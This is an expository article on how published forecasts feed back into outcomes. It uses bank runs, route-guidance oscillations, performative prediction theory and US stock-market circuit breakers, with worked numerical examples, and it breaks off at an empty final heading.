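# Stabilizers against forecast stampedes in multi-agent systems

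## How published forecasts change what they forecast

A forecast stampede is a movement that grows because agents act on forecasts, their actions shift the outcome, and the shifted outcome influences the next forecasts. The agents may be depositors, drivers, voters, traders or computer programs. Stampedes matter because a small error shared by many agents can lead to a large movement that no underlying fact justifies. A stabilizer is any rule or design meant to keep such a movement from growing or to end it sooner. Examples include trading halts, slower updating and withheld information.

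The most familiar stampede is a bank run. On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which was based in California and had many customers in the technology industry, announced a sale of securities and a plan to raise capital. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review of the failure, depositors withdrew over $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected another $100 billion to leave on 10 March, the day the Californian regulator closed the bank. Banking Dive, a trade news site, put the first day's outflow at $42 billion. Together with the expected $100 billion, that was 81 per cent of the bank's deposits at the end of 2022.

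A depositor with uninsured money on 9 March had to forecast how many others would withdraw, because waiting was safe if few did but might cost her the money if many did. Each withdrawal she heard about was a reason to expect more. Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, thought technology had sped this up. Legal Dive quoted him as saying that social media let depositors "instantly spread concerns about a bank run". In a later speech (Federal Reserve, 2025), he recalled that the run soon spread to other banks.

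But Silicon Valley Bank had failed its own internal liquidity tests and removed hedges against rising interest rates, so some depositors would have had good reason to leave even if nobody had been watching anybody else. How many cannot be determined from the outflow figures. Separating those withdrawals from the ones caused by depositors watching each other requires two terms. The counterfactual outcome is what would have happened had the forecast not been published or used, and the induced outcome is what happens once people have the forecast and act on it. In a real run, observers see only the induced outcome.

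### Forecasts that fulfil or defeat themselves

Only fiction offers an example of a bank run caused solely by a forecast. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) invented the Last National Bank, which is solvent and flourishing in 1932 until its customers hear a rumour that it is insolvent. They queue to withdraw their savings, the queue frightens others into joining, and the bank fails within two days. Merton used "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also noted that the person who spread the rumour can point to the ruined bank as proof of having been right, though the bank would have lasted for years without the rumour.

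In a footnote, Merton called the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", in which people react to a forecast in a way that makes it fail. In the standard example, a traffic service predicts that a route will be quiet, drivers switch to it, and the route fills up. A self-defeating forecast can still serve its purpose. As *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out, doctors sometimes predict an illness in order to prevent it.

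Bank runs and traffic jams differ in how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, while drivers looking for an empty road are hermits. Most real groups presumably contain some of each, and the balance between them determines whether a published forecast moves people toward the predicted behavior or away from it.

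Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace economists' concern about this problem to Oskar Morgenstern. In 1928, before Merton's work, he argued that any economic forecast with enough authority and reach would change the economy it described, making accurate economic forecasting impossible. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, responded by asking whether a forecaster could allow for people's reactions in advance and publish a forecast that would still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts, and Simon studied election polls.

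Their answer was yes, provided that the outcome stays within limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps. A simple graph shows why. The forecast runs along the bottom of a square and the resulting outcome up the side, both from 0 to 1, so the two are equal along the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Because the outcome responds without jumps, its graph is an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge, and any such line must touch the diagonal somewhere. That point is called a fixed point, and it represents a forecast that comes true once people have reacted to it.

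A fixed point may exist without anyone being able to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know exactly how people respond to the forecast, including how far they believe it. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a more general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 argument also does not show that the fixed point is a good outcome.

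### A model with two runs

One equation is enough to show how these cases differ:

y = b + g(m − c)

Here y is the induced outcome, b is the counterfactual outcome, m is the average published forecast, and c is what people expected before they saw it. The feedback strength, g, is how far the outcome moves when the average forecast moves by one unit. It is positive when forecasts are self-fulfilling and negative when they are self-defeating. If the forecast only confirms what people already expected, m equals c and the outcome stays at b.

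Let y be the percentage of deposits that customers withdraw from a bank. Suppose they would withdraw 10 per cent if no forecast were published (b = 10), and that people had expected 5 per cent (c = 5). These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Silicon Valley Bank or any other bank. Forecasters first publish 10, which would have been correct if they had not published it. After that, they publish the last outcome they saw, while b and c stay constant.

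With g = 0.5, the forecast of 10 is 5 points above what people expected, half of that turns into extra withdrawals, and the outcome is 12.5. If the forecasters then publish 12.5, the outcome is 13.75. Each step is half the size of the one before, and the series converges to the fixed point, 15. A forecast of 15 is perfectly accurate, but a third of the withdrawals it predicts would not have happened without it.

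Now let g = 1.2. The forecasts run 10, 16, 23.2, 31.8, and each increase is a fifth larger than the one before. The ninth forecast would pass 100 per cent, so something has to stop the series sooner. Either the bank runs out of cash or a regulator closes it. If the only limit is that customers cannot withdraw more than everything they have deposited, the correct public forecast is 100 per cent, meaning that every depositor will leave. The bank still satisfies both conditions of the 1954 theorem.

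When g is below 1, the fixed point lies at c + (b − c)/(1 − g). The original surprise of 5 points doubles at g = 0.5 and grows tenfold at g = 0.9, which would put withdrawals at 55 per cent. So a mathematically stable system can still turn a modest surprise into a very large movement.

Negative feedback produces swings instead. The same numbers could be the percentage of a city's drivers who take one bridge. With g = −0.5, the series goes 10, 7.5, 8.75, 8.1 and settles near 8.3. With g = −1.2, it goes 10, 4, 11.2, 2.6, 12.9, in widening swings between too many drivers on the bridge one day and too few the next.

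*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of this loop in machine learning and introduced the term "performative prediction" for a prediction whose publication or use changes the outcome it predicts. In the paper's simplest example, a lender's model rates an applicant as risky, so the lender charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Engineers usually respond to shifting data by retraining the model, but the new model shifts the data again. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error is suitably smooth and curved. Each round then shrinks the distance to the resting point by at least a constant factor, much as the distance halves in the bank example at g = 0.5. If any of these assumptions fails, retraining may never settle.

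They also analysed a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose heads would come up 60 per cent of the time if the forecaster said 50, and each point added to the forecast raises the true chance by a quarter of a point. A forecast of about 63 per cent would match the chance it produces. But a forecaster who wants the smallest average squared error should announce 70, although heads will then come up only 65 per cent of the time, because the exaggeration makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A forecaster paid only for accuracy therefore has a reason both to fit the world as it stands and to push it to where it is easier to fit. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call the first learning and the second steering.

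The bank model omits much of what happens in a real run, where feedback probably strengthens as the queue grows, b changes as news arrives, and some forecasters have larger audiences than others. Richer models can be less stable. Piliouras and Yu (2022) proved in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* that many learning forecasters with enough combined influence can produce chaos.

### Where a stabilizer can act

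In both bank runs, forecasters set each new forecast equal to the last outcome. They could instead close only part of the gap between their last forecast and the last outcome. The share they close in one round is the update rate, η. Half-steps (η = 0.5) stabilize the forecasts for the bridge with g = −1.2, which go 10, 7, 7.3 and then barely move. For the bank with g = 1.2, half-steps only slow the rise. The forecasts go 10, 13, 16.3, 19.9, and each increase is still larger than the one before. The delay may be useful if someone uses it to find out what b really is.

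A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically stops everyone from acting when a set threshold is crossed. During the halt, g is effectively zero because no forecast can turn into a withdrawal or a sale. What happens at the reopening depends on what people learned during the halt. If m is as high as before and g returns to 1.2, the run picks up where it left off.

Other stabilizers target the errors in m. When a thousand forecasters err independently, their errors largely cancel in the average, and depositors react to something close to the truth. Correlated errors do not cancel. A single shared error of one point in the first forecast shrinks to 0.5 and then 0.25 if g is 0.5, but grows to 1.2, 1.44 and 1.73 if g is 1.2. A permanent bias is more serious. If every forecaster always publishes one point more than the last outcome, then at g = 0.9 the outcome settles nine points higher than it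 otherwise would. This is a reason to want forecasters who use different models or data.

Limiting how many people see the forecast lowers g itself. If only half the depositors see m and the rest carry on as before, a feedback strength of 1.2 falls to 0.6, and the series settles at 17.5 per cent instead of exploding. This calculation assumes that the other half remain unaware of the forecast, which is doubtful once people are queuing in the street.

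Another option is to change what forecasters are paid for. Forecasters paid for matching the induced outcome have an incentive to keep raising their forecasts, to 15 or 100 per cent. If they are paid for matching the counterfactual outcome, b, they should publish 10 per cent and leave it there, in which case withdrawals stop at 12.5 per cent with weak feedback and 16 per cent with strong feedback. However, nobody observes b once the forecast is out, and the usual proper scoring rules reward honest reporting only when the forecaster cannot affect the outcome.

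### Four yardsticks

The size of the movement is the largest gap between the induced outcome and the counterfactual one. At g = 0.5 the gap approaches 5 points, and at g = 1.2 it reaches 90. In a simulation, a researcher can switch the forecast off and measure the gap directly. A randomised experiment can estimate it by comparing groups that saw a forecast with groups that did not. A historical market happened only once, so any estimate of the outcome without the forecast, or without the stabilizer, rests on assumptions.

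Time to recover is how long the outcome takes to return to what the underlying facts support. It needs to be measured separately because a stabilizer can improve one of the two measures and worsen the other. For example, half-steps reduce the bank's early outflows but also slow the forecasters' corrections once the panic is over.

Accuracy is the most misleading of the four, because a forecast can match the induced outcome and still be far from the counterfactual one. A forecast of 100 for the bank at g = 1.2 has no error by the usual measure. Palacio-Vera reaches a similar conclusion for groups consisting only of trackers, where a fully believed public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible.

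Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always efficiently find calibrated forecasts, meaning that events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. The proof holds however the forecasts affect the outcome, even if the effect jumps suddenly, as long as the outcome stays within limits. He also proves that such forecasts can still explain none of the variation in what happens. Suppose an event is certain when the forecast is above 60 per cent, impossible when it is below 40 per cent, and a coin toss in between. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict which events will happen. A forecaster who always says 100 per cent is right every time. Any claim of accuracy therefore has to state which outcome the forecasts were accurate about.

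To get a calmer outcome, people may give up trades, access to their money, and information. The lost information is easy to overlook because damping reduces justified movements as well as unjustified ones. If the bank is insolvent and b is 60 rather than 10, a rule that hides the forecast or slows the response keeps customers in the bank longer. Those who stay longest are likely to be the ones with the fewest other ways of finding out that it is failing.

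## Slower updating: congested roads and a model of many learning forecasters

If a traffic service reports that road A is clear, drivers may crowd onto it and soon get a new message sending them back to road B, and traffic can keep swinging between the two. Transport researchers call this overreaction. In *Dynamic network models and driver information systems*, Ben-Akiva, de Palma and Kaysi (1991) modeled how new information changes drivers' routes and departure times, and concluded that measuring the size of the effects would take further research.

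In the doctoral thesis *Framework and Models for the Provision of Real-Time Driver Information*, Kaysi (1992) mentions a French radio service whose advice to holidaymakers on routes and departure days had caused overreaction. Kaysi also mentions a 1979 simulation by Kobayashi in which traffic could oscillate between routes once 90 per cent of drivers followed shortest-route advice. Kaysi then simulated a morning peak on a small two-route network, running 200 days for each setting. An average trip took about 27.5 minutes, and the system updated its advice every 2.5 minutes.

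Even when the system knew future demand perfectly, guidance cut the average delay by at most 4.6 per cent, and only when 20 or 30 per cent of drivers received it. The benefit shrank as that share rose. When most drivers were guided, as few as half of them were on the route that turned out to be faster, no better than chance. Even then, the longest delays were about 18 per cent shorter than with no guidance.

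Traffic information is always somewhat old, which is part of the trouble. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (Krall, Burg and colleagues, 2021) isolates this effect in a model with two identical roads, a constant stream of arriving cars, and drivers who usually but not always pick the road reported as faster. The model starts with slightly more cars on one road than on the other. When the reports lag only a little, the imbalance swings back and forth and dies out. Beyond a critical lag, the swings grow because drivers keep choosing the same road for longer before the reports reflect the change. Eventually one road becomes so dense that cars leave it more slowly than they enter. Nearly every new driver then chooses the other road, which jams as well. With up-to-date reports, the two roads would have carried the same traffic without difficulty.

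Krall and colleagues found the same growing swings when they simulated individual cars on a five-by-five street grid, but left the size of the effect in real street networks to later work. *Realizing Wardrop Equilibria with Real-Time Traffic Information* (2009) simulated drivers choosing between a freeway with a stalled vehicle and a slower bypass. Oscillations always developed once drivers began taking the bypass in response to reported travel times. The reports were smoothed averages, but they still lagged because they included a car's travel time only after the car had finished the route.

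### The limit on the update rate

The basic model gives a precise limit on how fast forecasters can safely react. If their forecast is some distance away from the fixed point, the outcome is g times that distance away. With an update rate of η, the new forecast keeps a share 1 − η of the old distance and takes a share η of the outcome's distance, which gives

new distance = [1 − η(1 − g)] × old distance

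The movement dies out if the factor in square brackets lies between −1 and 1. If the factor is negative, the forecast overshoots the fixed point.

Let m be the forecast delay on road A in minutes, and let g be −1.5, so that each extra minute in the forecast drives away enough cars to cut the real delay by 1.5 minutes. Suppose the delay would be 10 minutes without a forecast and drivers had expected 5. The fixed point is then 7. With full updating (η = 1) the factor is −1.5, and the forecasts run 10, 2.5, 13.75. The next would be negative, which is impossible for a delay, so road A is empty and the delay is 0. From then on the forecasts alternate between 0 and 17.5 minutes.

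With η = 0.5 the factor is −0.25 and the forecasts go 10, 6.25, 7.19, 6.95. The limit is η = 0.8, where the factor is −1 and the forecasts alternate between 10 and 4 indefinitely. In general the limit is 2/(1 − g), which is above 1 when g lies between −1 and 1, so full updating is safe in that range. At g = −9 the limit is only 0.2. Old information lowers it further. If forecasters in the road example hear of each outcome one round late, the limit drops from 0.8 to 0.67, and with a two-round delay it drops to about 0.53. This matches the critical lag that Krall and colleagues found, in that a speed of reaction that is safe with fresh reports can be unsafe with old ones.

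Updating more slowly than necessary is also a problem, because the forecast stays wrong for longer. In the road example, η = 0.4 would bring the forecast to 7 in a single step, whereas η = 0.1 needs about eight rounds to close nine-tenths of the gap. If an accident has just blocked the road, drivers receive a misleading forecast during those rounds.

Several traffic studies used some version of a lower η. In *Using microsimulation feedback for trip adaptation for realistic traffic in Dallas*, a planning program repeatedly moved trips to whichever route had been faster in the last simulated run, and traffic swung between routes from one run to the next. When the swings became clearly visible, the researchers discarded the latest plans and made new ones that re-routed a smaller percentage of trips. *Routing Apps May Deteriorate Performance in Traffic Networks* (Bianchin and Pasqualetti, 2020)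 found oscillations in a mathematical model of drivers who all use routing apps, and proposed controls that regulate how quickly travellers react to congestion.

In a small laboratory experiment described in *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013), nine people repeatedly chose between two routes, and traffic was in balance when six of them took the first. Left to themselves, they switched more than they needed to. In the last treatment, the experimenters advised just enough players to switch to reach the balance and advised the others to stay where they were. Overreaction was lower than in any other treatment, even though the balance point kept moving. The experimenters could give this advice only because they knew where the balance would be in the next round, which a real traffic service would have to estimate.

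In one of Kaysi's results, more frequent advice reduced overreaction, which seems to contradict all this. With updates every 30 seconds, and a check that each piece of advice would still be right after drivers had responded to it, the average delay barely rose even when everyone was guided. In the best case, which again assumed perfect knowledge of demand, over 95 per cent of guided drivers were on the faster route. But with updates every 30 seconds, only 30 seconds' worth of cars follow any one message before the system measures the queues again, a tenth as many as with five-minute updates. So the frequent updates made the response to each measurement smaller, as a low η does. A large response to a single reading causes overshooting, and people can avoid it either by responding less or by taking readings more often.

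Smoothing the data is a less reliable way to slow updating. Krall and colleagues tried reporting travel times averaged over a past period. When reports lagged by ten times as long as it takes to drive an empty road, even short averaging periods let the roads carry more traffic before they jammed. When the lag was only as long as that drive, averaging always made matters worse. Averaging adds its own lag, because an average over the past hour describes the road as it was, on average, half an hour ago.

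Slower updating cures overshooting, but it only delays a self-fulfilling runaway such as a bank run. With g = 1.2 the factor is 1 + 0.2η, which is above 1 for every positive η. At η = 0.25 it is 1.05, so the distance from the fixed point grows by 5 per cent a round instead of 20. Forecast withdrawals rise from 10 per cent to 11.5, 13.1 and 14.7, and they pass 100 per cent at the thirtieth forecast instead of the ninth. When g is between 0 and 1, smaller steps just make the forecasts converge more slowly.

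### When many forecasters learn at once

Piliouras and Yu studied the overshooting case with forecasters who learn from their errors. Each of n forecasters predicts the same outcome from the same features, for example an asset's price from macroeconomic data. A forecaster's model is a set of weights, one for each feature, which are never negative and add up to one. With two features, a single number p describes the model, because the weights are p and 1 − p.

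The predictions then push the outcome down. Forecaster i has an influence λ_i, and

y = baseline − (λ_1 × prediction 1 + … + λ_n × prediction n) + noise

Let L be the sum of all the influences. If every forecaster predicts one unit more, the outcome falls by L, so g = −L in the basic model's terms. In Piliouras and Yu's market example, λ_i represents a hedge fund's capital. The minus sign suits roads better than markets, because a fund that buys an asset expecting its price to rise will usually push the price up.

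After each round, every forecaster updates her weights using the exponentiated gradient rule. She calculates how much her squared error would have changed if she had put slightly more weight on each feature. She then multiplies each weight by an exponential factor, which is smaller the more that weight added to her error, and rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The learning rate determines how far these factors are from one. Like η in the basic model, it controls how fast forecasters update, but it scales proportional changes in the weights rather than being the share of a gap to close.

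The first theorem takes the influences as given. Under some technical conditions, the models converge to a performatively stable point if the learning rate is small enough. At such a point, each forecaster's model has the lowest error it can achieve on the data that all the models together produce. The theorem covers any number of features, and forecasters may learn at different rates as long as the ratio between the fastest and the slowest stays bounded.

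Under the second theorem, a system with two features and a common learning rate, however small, becomes chaotic in the sense defined by Li and Yorke once the total influence L is large enough. In the proof, all forecasters start with the same model and therefore always agree, which reduces the system to one formula for updating p. Piliouras and Yu show that when L is large, some path of p rises at its first step and is below its starting point after the third. Such a path implies that p can also cycle with a period of exactly three rounds. Li and Yorke had proved in 1975 that a cycle of three implies cycles of every length. It also implies an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together but also keep moving apart.

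An uncountable set can still be a vanishingly small part of the possible starting points, so the theorem does not show that most paths behave like this. The only evidence for that is the simulation, which has L = 14, a learning rate of 0.05 and a fixed point at p = 0.7. If p starts at 0.2, the updating formula gives 0.998, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and Piliouras and Yu saw no sign of p settling over 100 rounds. With smaller learning rates, p converged to 0.7. They found the same two patterns when the forecasters had only noisy estimates of their errors.

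The simulated system follows almost the same rule as the road with g = −1.5. Near the fixed point, each round multiplies the forecasts' distance from it by 1 − 4.2 × (learning rate) × (1 + L), where 1 + L is the same as 1 − g. At a learning rate of 0.05, the forecasts stop converging to the fixed point once L exceeds about 8.5. If each forecaster has an influence of 1, at most eight can learn together without making the system unstable. Halving the learning rate raises this limit to eighteen.

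If forecasters keep joining and each brings influence of her own, any fixed learning rate eventually becomes too fast, and all of them, including the first ones, have to keep slowing down. It's not obvious how they would know when to slow down, because no forecaster sees the total influence directly. But if ten new navigation apps merely divide up the drivers who already used the old ones, L stays the same and the number of apps makes no difference. Piliouras and Yu write that chaos is inevitable as the number of agents increases, which is true only if total influence increases too.

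The feedback in this model is always self-defeating. The weights stay between 0 and 1, so the models cannot grow without limit, although the outcome can swing L times as far as the models do. The chaos theorem therefore concerns forecasters who keep overshooting and does not apply to bank runs.

### What low regret guarantees

Before 2026, proofs that retraining settles down generally had to assume that people respond weakly and smoothly to the forecasts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removed that assumption by using regret. A forecaster's regret after T rounds is her total loss minus the total loss that the best single, unchanging model would have had on the same data. A learning method has "no regret" if this difference grows more slowly than T, so that the average regret per round shrinks to zero. Gradient descent qualifies when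 the loss is convex and the steps shrink at a suitable rate. Piliouras and Yu's chaos theorem, by contrast, assumes a fixed learning rate.

Farina and Perdomo proved that any forecaster with low regret ends up with a performatively stable mixture of models, rather than a single stable model. To use the mixture, the forecaster deploys one of her T past models, chosen uniformly at random. On the data this produces, no fixed model would do better on average by more than her regret divided by T. The loss has to be bounded, but people may respond to the forecasts in any way, including by sudden jumps. Such jumps are common in practice, as when schools give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

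The proof starts from low regret, which means that her models did almost as well as the best fixed model on the data she saw. That data was partly random, but the noise in each round averages to zero given everything that happened before it, so the same comparison holds in expectation. For gradient descent on convex losses, the remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, so a hundred times as many rounds leave a tenth of the gap.

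The theorem does not cover her latest model or a single model made by averaging the parameters of all the others. When feedback is strong, a single stable model may not exist, and even if one does, finding it can be computationally intractable.

The result extends to many forecasters who influence each other's data. According to Farina and Perdomo, Narang and colleagues (2023) had already shown that repeated retraining and gradient descent converge in this setting if the forecasters' combined sensitivity is low enough. Each forecaster has a number that is higher when the models shift her data more strongly and lower when her loss is more sharply curved. The condition is that the squares of these numbers add up to less than 1. If every forecaster's number is 0.3, the condition holds for at most eleven forecasters.

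Farina and Perdomo need no such condition, only that each forecaster uses a no-regret method on her own losses. The stable object is a mixture of joint profiles, where a profile is the complete set of models that all the forecasters used in the same round. Someone draws one past round at random, and every forecaster deploys her model from that round. The most any forecaster could then gain by switching to a fixed model of her own is small and shrinks to zero as T grows. This holds for any number of forecasters with any amount of influence, but they all have to use the same round. The guarantee would no longer apply if competing navigation companies each drew a past model independently.

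The theorem doesn't limit how far the outcome swings. Farina and Perdomo write that common learning methods prevent runaway feedback loops, and this is right in the sense that forecasters lose their reason to keep changing models. But the outcome itself can keep swinging. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is above 0.5 and 1 otherwise. A forecaster who retrains on the latest outcome alone will publish 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. If she retrains on the whole history, her forecast is the average of all past outcomes, which approaches 0.5. Her regret is low and her mixture of models is stable, but the outcome is still either 0 or 1 in every round. If 1 stands for a jammed road and 0 for an empty one, an average near 0.5 means the road is jammed about half the time and empty the rest. No fixed forecast would have had a noticeably smaller average error.

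## Market-wide trading halts in the United States since 1987

An exchange can temporarily stop traders from acting on their forecasts, though it cannot make them revise those forecasts more slowly. American exchanges adopted a rule for such halts after the crash of October 1987. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6 per cent on Monday 19 October, after losing 6 per cent and then 9 per cent in the previous two weeks.

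The President's Working Group on Financial Markets (1998), made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the securities and futures regulators, published a staff account of those days. On the Monday, reports of quotes and trades often ran late. By midday on Tuesday, heavy selling had stopped trading in many stocks, and several options and futures exchanges had suspended trading without coordinating. Rumours spread that some clearing houses, which guarantee payment between buyers and sellers, were in financial trouble. Prices rallied that afternoon, averting a wider crisis.

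So the crash had produced trading halts without any rule. In January 1988 a presidential task force under Nicholas Brady argued that exchanges should plan halts instead of relying on "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". *Critical Market Crashes* explains that a planned halt would also give brokers time to contact clients for new instructions or more margin. Margin is the money that investors must deposit to cover possible losses, and they owe more when prices fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, hoped that a pause would let buyers notice the lower prices and come forward. It did not intend the rule to keep prices from reaching a new level.

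If a trader doesn't know why others are selling, a falling price is itself a reason for her to forecast a further fall. During a halt, she can try to find out whether there is bad news or the sellers just need cash.

### The rule and its earlier versions

The rule the exchanges adopted in 2012 uses the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. If the index falls 7 per cent below its previous close, all US stock and options trading stops for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes. Each of these halts can happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m.; the market normally closes at 4 p.m. A fall of 20 per cent at any time ends trading for the day.

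During a 15-minute halt, traders can still send and cancel orders on most exchanges, but no exchange matches them. Each stock's main exchange then holds an auction to set the price at which trading restarts.

The exchanges' *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021) traces how the triggers have changed. The table omits the shorter halts that applied late in the day. Until April 1998 the exchanges set the triggers in Dow points, and the percentages for that period are what those points equaled at the time.

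| Approved | First trigger | Second trigger | Third trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%): 1 hour | 400 points (19%): 2 hours | none |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%): 30 minutes | 400 points (7%): 1 hour | none |
| January 1997 | 350 points (5.4%): 30 minutes | 550 points (8.5%): 1 hour | none |
| April 1998 | 10%: 1 hour | 20%: 2 hours | 30%: rest of the day |
| May 2012 | 7%: 15 minutes | 13%: 15 minutes | 20%: rest of the day |

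The triggers were set in points, so as share prices rose, they corresponded to smaller and smaller percentage falls. The SEC had urged the exchanges to raise the triggers substantially, and thought the January 1997 levels were still too low.

### 27 October 1997

The rule first stopped trading on 27 October 1997. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow came within seven points of the 350-point trigger, then recovered about 70 points. It reached the trigger at 2:36 p.m., down 4.54 per cent. Most traders waited for the 30 minutes to pass. After trading resumed at 3:06 p.m., the Dow lost another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the 550-point trigger at 3:30 p.m. The second halt was meant to last an hour, which ended trading for the day with the index down 7.18 per cent. The next morning it fell another 2.6 per cent before closing 4.7 per cent up.

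The staff of the President's Working Group looked for a magnet effect, in which a price tends to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt. They found no clear sign of one before the first halt, at 2:36 p.m. Prices had recovered after nearly reaching the threshold at 1:59 p.m., and trading volume did not rise noticeably just before the halt.

The second halt looked more suspicious. Stocks in the S&P 500 fell by 0.01 per cent a minute in the morning, 0.03 per cent a minute between 1:03 and 2:35 p.m., and 0.10 per cent a minute after the reopening. Trading also became more expensive, as the effective spread, a measure of what traders lose by buying and selling at slightly different prices, rose from 10.6 cents a share in the morning to 18.1 cents after the reopening. It was 9.7 cents in the same late period on 23 October, a calmer day that the staff used for comparison.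 Investors who feared having to hold their shares overnight had a good reason to sell before 3:30 p.m.

But the steepest one-minute falls came at around 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25 p.m., and the decline slowed just before the trigger. The staff concluded that a single event in such a volatile market could not establish a magnet effect. Another possibility is that the halt only delayed selling. Averaged over both the half-hour halt and the trading after it, the fall after 3:06 p.m. was about 0.04 per cent a minute, not much faster than before the halt. But the staff found no large build-up of orders during the halt, which counts against this explanation.

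They were more confident that neither halt had been necessary. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54 per cent on 11 earlier days since 1945, and on 27 October firms had few problems with cash, credit or carrying out orders. Also, if the early close had fallen on a day when many options and futures expired, firms could have suffered severe losses on positions they had no chance to adjust.

The exchanges raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 per cent in April 1998. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, the Dow fell about 9 per cent within minutes and rebounded without setting off a halt. Many people thought a halt would have helped, and the exchanges lowered the triggers. Each time, they were correcting for the most recent episode because they had almost no other evidence.

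### The four halts of March 2020

The present rule stopped trading four times in eight trading days at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, each time for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7 per cent. The percentages below come from the report of the MWCB Working Group and compare the index with its previous close.

| Date | Trading stopped | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
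| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

The first three halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening, after bad news overnight or at the weekend. On 9 March the index recovered after the halt to 5.5 per cent down, then fell again. Much the same happened on 12 March. On 16 March the halt came so early that most of the index's stocks had not yet had their opening auction. Prices were lower when trading resumed, recovered over the day and fell again towards the close. On 18 March the market started falling at about 10:45 a.m., took two hours to reach the trigger, fell further after the halt and then rallied.

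The halt procedures worked, in that the exchanges stopped trading in more than 9,000 stocks and other securities on time, and every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The auctions after the halts were smaller than normal opening auctions, but when the Working Group added them to the opening auctions from earlier on the same mornings, the total was about the same as in January 2020. The group inferred that the halts had not driven buyers and sellers away.

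The group also measured how much quoted prices jumped from one second to the next. These jumps were larger than usual on the days with halts and became smaller soon after trading reopened. The group concluded that they fell to nearly the January level, but its detailed analysis shows this only for exchange-traded products, such as index funds. For other stocks, the jumps returned to the level of the surrounding weeks, which were themselves very turbulent.

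It is less clear how much traders could learn during the halts. Connault (2020), who analysed the first halt for the stock exchange IEX, found that the public data feed carried almost no live information while trading was stopped. Traders needed the exchanges' proprietary feeds to follow incoming orders, and even these could be hard to interpret. Just before one large fund reopened, the highest bid in Nasdaq's order book was $205 and the lowest offer was $187, whereas in normal trading such orders would have been matched at once. Connault also noted that computers do not need 15 minutes to run an auction. Some mass cancellations of orders looked to him like human decisions, but he thought only traders could say whether the time had been useful.

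The Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. It recommended making the 2012 rule permanent without changing the triggers or the length of the halts. It also wanted firms to take part in annual tests, fewer trades to be reported after a halt had begun, and the S&P 500 calculation to have an independent backup. The group built on the work of an earlier task force, which had discussed whether halts so soon after the opening made sense. Several task force members had doubts after 9 March but changed their minds as traders got used to the halts.

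The task force also prompted a change to futures trading. Before each of the first three halts, S&P 500 futures had hit the 5 per cent limit on overnight falls, so nobody could see how much lower traders expected stocks to open. The futures exchange CME widened the limit to 7 per cent in October 2020 and now lets futures resume trading five minutes before stocks. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, also praised the halts but asked for closer coordination between stocks and futures before the opening.

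The Working Group consisted of the exchanges and the securities industry's self-regulator, with advisers from large trading and investment firms, so those who ran the rule also judged it. A later study also came from the exchanges, through their global trade association, the World Federation of Exchanges. The federation announced it in a press release titled *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*. Its researchers used detailed records of trades and quotes for stocks at the bottom of the S&P 500 and others just outside it. They compared returns, volatility, spreads and the balance of buying and selling before and after the halts. On average, returns stabilized, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative after the halts. The results were about the same for stocks inside and outside the index.

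Evidence on trading costs is mixed. The federation's paper, *Circuit breakers and market quality*, reports in its abstract that trading costs fell after the halts. But Investment Executive, a financial news outlet, quoted a passage in which the researchers reported wider gaps between buying and selling prices and attributed them to greater uncertainty. Costs may have risen at first and fallen later, or the two statements may refer to different measures.

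A separate study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* (Li and Yao, 2023), supports the less favourable finding. Volatility and quoted spreads rose immediately after the reopenings. But trading volume also rose, and buyers came forward, especially for the stocks that had fallen hardest, as the SEC had hoped in 1988. Li and Yao judged the circuit breakers favourably overall.

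### Did traders rush to sell before the halts?

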